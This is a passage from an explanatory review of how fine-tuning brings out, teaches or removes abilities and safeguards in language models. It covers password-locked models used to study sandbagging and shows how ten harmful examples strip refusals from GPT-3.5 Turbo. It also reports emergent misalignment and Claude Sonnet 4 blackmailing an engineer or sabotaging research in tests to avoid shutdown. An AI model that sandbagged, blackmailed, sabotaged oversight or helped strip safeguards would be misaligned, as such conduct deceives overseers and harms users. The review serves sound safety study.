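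An earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), counted trained weights instead of bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A change this small can't hold much of the skill itself, and the same is true of the 207 numbers that RoBERTa-Large needed to compare sentences.

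### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

In most experiments, nobody knows for certain what the original model could do. Researchers can solve this problem by hiding an ability themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Without the password, a coding model with seven billion weights wrote programs like those of a model with one billion. The password restored the full ability, so the researchers knew that the model still had it and how strong it was. They then tried to recover the ability by further training without the password.

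On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs and solving mathematics problems, one good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Going from 4 examples to 512 made little difference. The exception was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, which took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorise. To a model that is guessing, the correct letter out of four provides only 2 bits of information, while a whole program can provide far more.

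Training on one kind of problem also unlocked the ability to solve other kinds, sometimes even those locked behind a different password. Training worked less well when many of the examples were wrong or when the model could not imitate them closely. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance without good examples if the researchers could recognise a good answer and the model's starting answers were not too poor. Both methods could miss abilities that exceed the testers' own, because the testers may be able neither to write a good answer nor to recognise one.

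Nobody can learn to program from one program, so the skill must have come from the model's weights. Roger, one of Greenblatt's co-authors, describes preliminary experiments in which Greenblatt found that training a locked model on two poor answers from a weak model improved its performance. Poor answers can't teach good programming, so the training apparently disrupted the model's tendency to underperform. The training method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses no human labels, yet it matched or exceeded human supervision on a variety of tasks. Because the model receives no outside answers, it can hardly be learning facts that it lacked.

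Later studies confirmed that fine-tuning is good at undoing such locks. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared it with other methods and found that it worked best. Putting worked examples in the prompt, or writing the beginning of the model's answer, worked fairly well, but adding directions to the model's activations did not. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used locked models as stand-ins for models that sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability in a test. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in all of the locked models.

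Taylor and colleagues also found that training on other tasks did not remove the underperformance, so testers can't rely on the spread from one ability to another that Greenblatt and colleagues saw. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved after being given a correct answer, so a sudden improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. And a lock that researchers trained into a model may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises in some other way, because it may be a thin layer over an intact ability, like the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. Greenblatt and colleagues partly tested this objection on a simple task by training models with a lock from the beginning, and got broadly similar results.

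By August 2026, one alternative performed as well as fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that works on a model's activations and uses about 40 pairs of runs. In each pair, the model answers honestly in one run and underperforms in the other. For password-locked models, however, the honest runs come from entering the password, which an outside tester would not have. In November, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still described supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach.

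### Half-known facts

A locked ability is complete but switched off. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is weaker, because some facts appeared only a few times in the training data. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, studied how fast a model learns such facts. They used the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical signs that gives every term an identifier, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (poor coordination). The identifiers are a useful test because each answer is clearly right or wrong and hard to work out from anything else.

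Before fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers asked it for the identifiers of 800 terms, 50 times each, with some randomness in its answers. If at least one answer was correct, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of that term. They then fine-tuned it on all 800 term-identifier pairs and tested it after each pass through the data.

At the start, the model's most probable answer was right for 2.8% of the terms. After 20 passes, it had learned 71.9% of them. Terms with latent knowledge took 2.9 passes on average, and the others took 11.4. By the end, the model had learned 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge and 69.7% of those without. It also learned terms faster when its latent knowledge was stronger. Among the terms with latent knowledge, those it got right in at least 10% of its samples took 1.0 pass on average, compared with 3.4 for the rest.

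Well-known terms are probably easier to learn anyway, so Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for how often the terms and identifiers appear in the medical literature. Averaged over training, the model was still more than two and a half times as likely to learn a term in any given pass with latent knowledge as without it.

Sampling doesn't cleanly separate half-known facts from missing ones. If a model gives the right identifier once in a hundred tries on average, there is a 60% chance that it won't appear in 50 samples. Some of the facts that seemed to be missing were therefore probably half-known, and the true contrast between the two groups may be larger than the measured one. The study also covers only one model and one set of training settings.

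In a further test, the model was trained on identifiers for half of a set of terms from a catalogue of gene functions and tested on the rest. Of the 379 unseen terms it had got wrong at first, it got 22 right at some point in training, mostly from the small group for which it had latent knowledge. Practice on other identifiers seems to have helped the model produce some that it partly knew. It got hardly any right among the terms for which it had no detectable knowledge.

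Training also disrupted the model's recall of facts it had known. Of 43 gene-function identifiers it got right at the start, it got 24 wrong at least once during training. Including identifiers in the training data protected them, but latent knowledge did not. One short training run can therefore strengthen some facts, teach others and disrupt a few more, and an average score would hide most of this.

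### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers have long argued about how far reinforcement learning can take a model, since it can reward only answers that the model sometimes produces. Their evidence also comes from sampling a model many times to find out what it can do.

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. To estimate it reliably, researchers generate *n* answers to each problem, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the number *c* that are correct. They then compute

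$$\mathrm{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked at random from the *n* are all wrong, and 𝔼 is the average over all problems.

The number of attempts can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The first model's pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is more than 99%. The second model scores 50% on both.

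Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same reversal in real models. They compared models from the Qwen and Llama families with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained versions did better when allowed one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Another trained model led by nearly 30 points at one attempt but fell behind as attempts increased.

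Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already give, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. The six training algorithms they compared gave similar results. Distillation from a stronger model did extend the range, which agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' finding that steering recovers much less of what a model learned from another model's reasoning.

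A model given this many attempts could reach some correct answers by guessing. Answers in the AIME, one of the mathematics competitions Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. They therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on an easier benchmark, and for 5 of the 6 they could judge on the AIME. Results were similar on programming problems, where guesses are very unlikely to pass all the tests. Luck explains little of the effect, although the AIME sample is very small.

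Other researchers replied that the training runs had been too short or badly organised. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. On some of these, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed every attempt. The gains were largest where the original was weakest, and pass@k did not improve on some mathematics problems that the original already handled well. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that making problems harder as the model improves can also take it beyond its original limits.

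A plausible reason is that training in stages can make rewards more common. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training gives it 16 attempts, it has less than a 0.2% chance of earning a reward, so training can hardly improve it. Practice on easier problems may raise the success rate to one in a hundred, which is often enough for the model to learn from. Each stage strengthens something the model can already do, but after several stages it may reliably solve problems that the original model would practically never have solved.

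Whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities was still debated in October 2026, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). Much of the evidence it reviews favours the view that training brings out existing ones. Pretrained models already backtrack and check their work, and in another 2026 study, starting the model's answer with a short cue such as "Alright" was enough to recover much of the gain from reinforcement learning. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", suggests that training has a more limited role, changing the model's decisions at a few important points in a solution.

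Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. Suppose a solution takes ten correct decisions, and the original model makes each of them one time in ten. It would produce the whole solution once in ten billion attempts, so in practice no tester would ever see it. The model could already produce the solution in principle, but so could random typing, given enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that their limit of up to 1,024 attempts is realistic, which is fair, but a model can fail to solve a problem within that limit and still have nearly everything it needs to solve it.

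Yue and colleagues' result is good evidence about the training runs they studied, which used models of up to 32 billion weights and the methods of early 2025. It is weaker evidence about the limits of reinforcement learning, since *ProRL* found exceptions by training for longer. An evaluator can sample the original model many times to find abilities that reinforcement learning could make reliable. But a long training run could still build up, in stages, an ability that doesn't appear in those samples.

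### Abilities missing from pretraining

The clearest way to study how fine-tuning teaches a new ability is to start with a model that never saw the relevant material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

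The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models substantially resisted as many as 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, about the length of two or three thousand books. Their resistance was more than ten times that of models given existing protections after pretraining. A single example, by contrast, was often enough to unlock a password-locked model. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap is very large, as one would expect if filtering keeps knowledge out of a model and a lock only hides it.

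Someone with enough suitable text and computing power could presumably overcome a filtered model's resistance and teach it what it had missed. Supplying the dangerous information in the prompt is quicker, and the filtered models could still use it there. Filtering had removed facts but left the general ability to read and reason about them, so a filtered model connected to a search engine may be less limited than it appears when tested on its own.

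The same question arises in biology with Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute in California. It learned to predict DNA sequences much as language models learn to predict text. As a precaution, its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning the model on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people could restore the abilities this had removed.

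The fine-tuned model became better at predicting the genomes of viruses it had not seen. It also did better than a copy fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, which suggests that the improvement came from the withheld kind of data and not just from more training on viruses. On one prediction task relevant to misuse, it scored 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning on a small dataset had therefore recovered part of the missing ability, though it was still weak.

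This looks easier than restoring knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies set different standards. Black and colleagues looked for any measurable improvement, while O'Brien and colleagues asked how far the filtered models stayed behind unfiltered ones. The two kinds of missing material may also differ in how much they share with what the models already knew. Evo 2 had learned from the genomes of many organisms, and viral genes use the same genetic code. A fact about a particular pathogen, like a medical identifier, may have to come from the training data.

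How well filtering works therefore depends on how much of the missing ability fine-tuning can rebuild from what remains. A developer can find out only by trying to fine-tune the model, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models before releasing them.

### From redirecting to teaching

These results suggest a range between bringing out an existing ability and teaching a new one. Fine-tuning can redirect a complete ability, make an unreliable one more reliable, combine parts the model has never used together, or teach something the model lacked. The original model shows different signs of the ability in each case.

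| Effect of fine-tuning | What tests of the original model can find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting | The full ability, under the right prompt or after a few training examples | Password-locked models |
| Sharpening | Occasional correct answers among many attempts | Half-known medical identifiers; most of the gains that Yue and colleagues studied |
| Recombining | The separate parts, but rarely or never the whole | Ward and colleagues' backtracking model; possibly *ProRL* |
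| Teaching | Little or nothing, even with many attempts | Identifiers that the model had never learned; biological knowledge missing from filtered models |

The amount of training needed generally rises down the table, from a single example to hundreds of millions of tokens, but a simple new fact can take less training than a complicated combination of old skills. The boundaries also depend on how thoroughly someone searches. An identifier that seems absent after 50 samples may appear after 500, which would move it from teaching to sharpening.

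Recombining is the hardest case for an evaluator of the original model. A test for the complete dangerous ability will not find it, and tests of the separate skills may raise no concern, since many of them are ordinary and useful. The original model can also fail a test yet need only a little more training to pass it. In the multiplication experiment, a model that had learned a skill in one notation could not yet do a later task, but it needed 10 to 100 times less training to learn that task.

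## How can a few training examples turn a model toward harm?

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that further training on one good example was often enough to restore it. Refusal training is somewhat similar, in that it leaves the model's knowledge in place and further training can undo it. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a model give malicious advice in response to innocent questions.

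### Ten examples

In 2023, Qi and colleagues published the best-known measurement of how easily fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published.

They first built a test from the two companies' own lists of forbidden uses. It has 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, such as malware, fraud and physical harm. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1, for a refusal, to 5, for an answer that carries out the request in full. The harm rate is the share of answers that scored 5. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, none of which appeared in the test.

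| Model | Measure | Original | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harm rate | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Average score | 1.13 | 4.75 | 4.71 | 4.82 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Harm rate | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Average score | 1.06 | 3.58 | 4.52 | 4.54 |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20, and the model then fully answered about 293 of the 330 requests. Ten examples can't contain the content of 293 answers, and if each covered one category, they would miss at least one of the 11 categories. The model was answering kinds of request it had not seen in training, so the knowledge in its answers must have come from the original weights, and the training had removed its refusals. Llama's harm rate also stopped rising after 50 examples.

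GPT-4 scored the answers, so the results depend on its judgement. Four of the researchers checked 400 of the answers themselves. When they and GPT-4 only had to sort answers into harmful and harmless, their agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Compliance and competence

A model may agree to help and then write something useless, in which case a high harm rate would exaggerate the danger. The scoring rules partly address this problem, because an answer gets a 5 only if it does what the user asked.

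Qi and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned model had lost general ability. On MT-Bench, a general test of language models scored from 1 to 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. On seven legal tasks, it improved on the three with free-form answers and got worse on the four with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. In one trial, the researchers asked for ten court cases about the fair use of copyrighted work. The original model gave hypothetical cases, and the fine-tuned one cited real ones.

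Removing the refusals therefore took away little of the model's ability, but it didn't make the model an expert. GPT-4 could judge whether an answer followed the request, but it couldn't reliably judge whether the instructions would work. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess how realistic or serious the harm would be. A weak model can offer only limited help, even without refusals. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could comply with every request about a pathogen and still lack the relevant facts. A harm rate measures how completely a safeguard failed, but a separate test of capability is needed to show how much that failure matters.

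### The first few words of an answer

Developers use far less data for safety training than for pretraining, so safety training has less opportunity to reshape the network. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Qi and colleagues estimate that the two models they tested were safety-trained on thousands or millions of examples, yet fine-tuning on a hundred examples undid most of that training.

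It also matters that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Given a harmful request, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained version of the same model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Google's pretrained Gemma-7B, the same words reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

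A pretrained model has seen many texts in which someone declines a request, and in few of them does the person then go on to fulfil it. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by raising the probability of a few opening words. Suppose *x* is a harmful request and *h* a harmful answer whose first token is *h*₁. The probability of the whole answer is

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

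where *h*<sub>>1</sub> is the rest of the answer. If a pretrained model starts to comply 70% of the time and then finishes the harmful answer 95% of the time, the product is 66.5%. Lowering the first factor to 1% brings the product down to about 1%, even if the second factor stays at 95%.

To find out whether real safety training works this way, the researchers fed harmful answers to an assistant and to its pretrained parent. At each position *k*, they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to every possible next token *v*:

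$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{assistant}}(v \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\ln \frac{p_{\text{assistant}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{p_{\text{pretrained}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero where the two models agree. In the example above, if the only two options are to refuse or comply, the divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.30) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.70), or about 1.14, at the first position and 0 at every later one. In the real Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was also much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

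The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse after it has started a harmful answer. People who write example refusals start refusing at the first word, so the examples rarely include a refusal that begins halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it produces almost no harmful continuations to penalize.

Refusals are easy to remove because safety training mostly changed the opening words of the model's answers. Fine-tuning on harmful answers pushes hardest on those same words, since the penalty for a word is larger when the model gave it a lower probability. A compliant opening with a probability of 0.01 brings a penalty of 4.6, while a later word with a probability of 0.95 brings one of only 0.05. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples in their 2024 study, its harm rate rose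 from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

In the most convincing test of this explanation, researchers limited how much fine-tuning could change the probabilities of a response's first five tokens. With this limit, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama's harm rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. For a Gemma assistant, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could impose this limit on its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

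Teaching the model to refuse later in an answer gave less protection against fine-tuning. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning reduced how often it completed a harmful answer, when given the first 40 tokens, from 57.0% to 4.5%. Harmful fine-tuning could still remove the refusals, although in several cases it had less effect than before. The opening words of an answer explain much of fine-tuning's effect, but evidently not all of it.

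All these models date from 2023 and 2024. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described the safety training of current models as shallow, but it relied on the 2024 study for that claim, so it is weak evidence about newer models. People still seem to remove refusals routinely, since models without them were on Hugging Face's trending list that month.

Models' activations seem to reflect whether an answer is harmful long after its opening words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted answers partway through with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and read the model's activations at that point. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more clearly these activations distinguished it from a harmless one. The models therefore contained the information needed to stop, which suggests that safety training had connected it to refusing mainly at the start of an answer.

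### Refusals before safety training

Pretrained models can refuse harmful requests before any safety training, even though pretraining only teaches them to continue text. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three pretrained models and their chat versions. The pretrained models refused 48% of them on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. The 48% figure is rough because the researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and because small changes to a prompt can alter what a pretrained model writes.

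In two of the three families, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training seemed to strengthen an existing mechanism. The researchers found a refusal direction in the chat models' activations. When they added it to the pretrained models' activations, those models refused more than 88% of harmful requests. Suppressing the direction stopped nearly all of the pretrained models' refusals.

Results differed for the third family, LLaMA 1 7B. The pretrained model refused about half of the harmful requests, often in a short, blunt sentence, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Suppressing the refusal direction worked in Vicuna but not in the pretrained model. Chat training had apparently added new ways of refusing as well as strengthening old ones.

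The difference may come from the training data. LLaMA 1's text was collected before ChatGPT appeared, while the newer models may have read ChatGPT's refusals on the web. Their developers may also have used filtered or synthetic text, which would make "pretrained" a less clear category. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, and that alone might explain its behaviour. Newer data can't fully explain the difference, because Du and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the more recent Llama-3.1-8B.

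Safety training thus seems to do some of both, in proportions that differ between models. To the extent that it only makes an existing response more common, a few examples can make that response rare again, because neither change requires the model to learn anything difficult.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on even a few harmful answers makes it give harmful answers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an effect that is much harder to predict. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for computer code, answered with code that had security flaws the requests had not asked for. The resulting model behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues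 named this effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two of the controls. Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code did not develop the problem. Neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The second control is more informative because its code was also flawed. It implies that the model learned from the circumstances in which the flaws appeared. Those circumstances matter because bad code can help students when a programmer offers it as an example, but it doesn't help a stranger when slipped into their project.

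The dataset had 6,000 coding requests, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The OpenAI team then got the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice in the same fields did not change in this way. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than almost comically wrong advice.

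Language models had written the bad answers in these datasets, so the fine-tuned model might have been copying traces of malice in the text. Wang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, which supplies no written answers to copy. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers in single fields, and it too became broadly misaligned. A series of scores carries much less information than thousands of written answers, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on something the model could already represent.

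### Persona features

To find out what that was, they used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning and tested the effect of adding each one to the original model. Ten of these features controlled misalignment most strongly.

They named the strongest feature "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a cartoon villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. The feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the main experiments from every well-behaved one. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

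A possible explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character the network can already represent. To predict novels, forum posts and film scripts, a network has to represent many kinds of character, some of them malicious. When it is then fine-tuned on bad answers about car maintenance, making such a character more active reduces the error on all of the examples at once. That character also has opinions about money and politics, so the network's answers on those subjects change too. In the written reasoning of the misaligned versions of o3-mini, the character was sometimes named, in one case as a "bad boy persona".

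The model could also learn a narrower solution, giving bad advice only about cars. *Follow the Gradient* cites evidence that the broad solution fits the training data with a lower penalty and is more stable. The broad solution may also need only a small change to the weights. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which researchers produced emergent misalignment by adjusting a single weight matrix with the smallest possible LoRA adapter. If that matrix had 4096 rows and columns, the adapter would contain 8,192 numbers, which leaves little capacity to encode a new character.

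Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, proposes instead that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier safety training and exposes the bad behaviour that safety training had hidden. If so, a model without safety training should change little. But Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. It had misbehaved only in a few narrow areas before fine-tuning, and afterwards it was about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Erosion therefore can't fully explain the effect of supervised fine-tuning. It may matter more in reinforcement learning, where the versions of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the standard ones.

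Later measurements are consistent with both accounts. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that training on bad advice made features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play more active in four open-weight models, and made features for refusal, safety and the model's identity as an assistant less active. They could reduce misalignment either by suppressing some of the first group or by strengthening some of the second.

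### How general the effect is

Vetter and colleagues trained four models, which had 7 to 27 billion weights, on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. They asked each fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Depending on the model and the subject, 17% to 35% of the answers were misaligned. For copies trained on good advice on the same subjects, the rate was never above 0.42%, or one answer in 240.

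The results also supported the persona explanation, with qualifications. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, a higher share than any fine-tuning run had produced. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. But only about a fifth of the features the researchers picked as likely causes produced misalignment, and the features that changed most during fine-tuning did not reliably have the strongest effect.

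Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for text that activated the important features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Wang and colleagues similarly found that text written by people produced broad misalignment only in models that were already slightly incoherent or slightly misaligned. Training on stories about villains is apparently not enough. The text may have to show an assistant behaving like a villain, or it may need some unidentified quality of machine-written prose.

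Domingues and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of models, including several from 2026. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested all 104 results on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded test items from the same field as the training data. For each behaviour, they compared the share of bad answers before fine-tuning, *r*, with the share afterwards, *r*′:

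$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

The result is the fraction of the possible worsening that took place. A rise from 50% to 70% gives 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Shift over all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
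| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Twelve of the 13 datasets had a harmless version with the same prompts but good answers, and training on the harmless versions produced almost no shift. Refusal rates changed by less than seven percentage points on average in every model, so emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues measured.

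The two newest models changed least, but this is thin evidence that developers have begun to solve the problem. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the LoRA adapters left an important part of 48 of its 64 layers untouched, so the training may have had less effect on it. Gemma-4-31B changed little on average but shifted substantially on deception. Size made no clear difference. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

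They also found problems with the standard way of measuring the effect, which asks the eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues' work and reports a single rate. On this measure, training on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 across the eight models. The original finding about GPT-4o therefore did not replicate in these models with this training procedure, although the broader test detected a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. The single rate is a fair guide to the size of a change but doesn't reliably show which behaviours changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

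Some apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Ministral-3-14B had the largest shift, but it also lost 6.7 points of capability, and a less capable model will give more false answers even if it is no more misaligned. Capability loss can't explain the whole pattern, since Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much and shifted far less. All eight models also gave incoherent answers more often after fine-tuning. The scoring excluded these answers, so the results for some models are based on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of answers.

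The effect is even weaker in ordinary practice. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems and found no broad misalignment, though the model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Few people who fine-tune a model have 6,000 consistently bad answers to train it on. Ordinary, harmless data can also make a model less safe, but that is a separate problem.

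### Training toward better behaviour

The same sensitivity to small datasets can help developers repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by training it on insecure code, then trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%.

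Such repairs may be less complete than these scores suggest. The model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Domingues and colleagues also cite 2026 research in which some common remedies only hid the problem. The repaired models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues.

Restoring a model's earlier behaviour is also easier than giving it good behaviour in situations its developer never covered in training. Anthropic faced the harder task with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged research in fictional tests when doing so would serve its goals or prevent its shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chat, but in the tests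 the model acted on its own with tools. They think that in these unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave in stories. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then used examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much such data, the rate fell to about 1%.

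A very different dataset worked as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In it, the user, rather than the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives careful advice. The quality of this advice was crucial. Claude had revised each answer to agree better with its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. When the researchers skipped this revision, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, barely lower than with no special training.

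The datasets' effects differed most on tests that did not resemble the training. Examples modelled on the fictional dilemmas improved scores on those dilemmas but not on separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can prevent a test from detecting a problem that remains. They saw this in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

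One possible explanation is a shortcut like the one in Jain and colleagues' letter-counting models. A model trained on 10,000 similar temptations can learn to recognise that type of story, whereas advice on many different dilemmas is harder to fit with a narrow rule. Training on stories and documents can also help. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on texts about the constitution and fiction about well-behaved AI systems, none of it aimed at the blackmail test.

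Smaller repairs are becoming quick and partly automatic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to correct ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one processor. The best methods also worked on larger models and on tests the agents had not used, and they did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers. But all ten faults already had public tests, which gave the agents a clear target.

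Progress is slower on faults that nobody has described so well. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic can choose its data, revise every answer and run its own audits over months. Most people who fine-tune a model have none of these advantages, and they are usually trying to improve something other than its character.

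## What does ordinary fine-tuning do to a model's safety?

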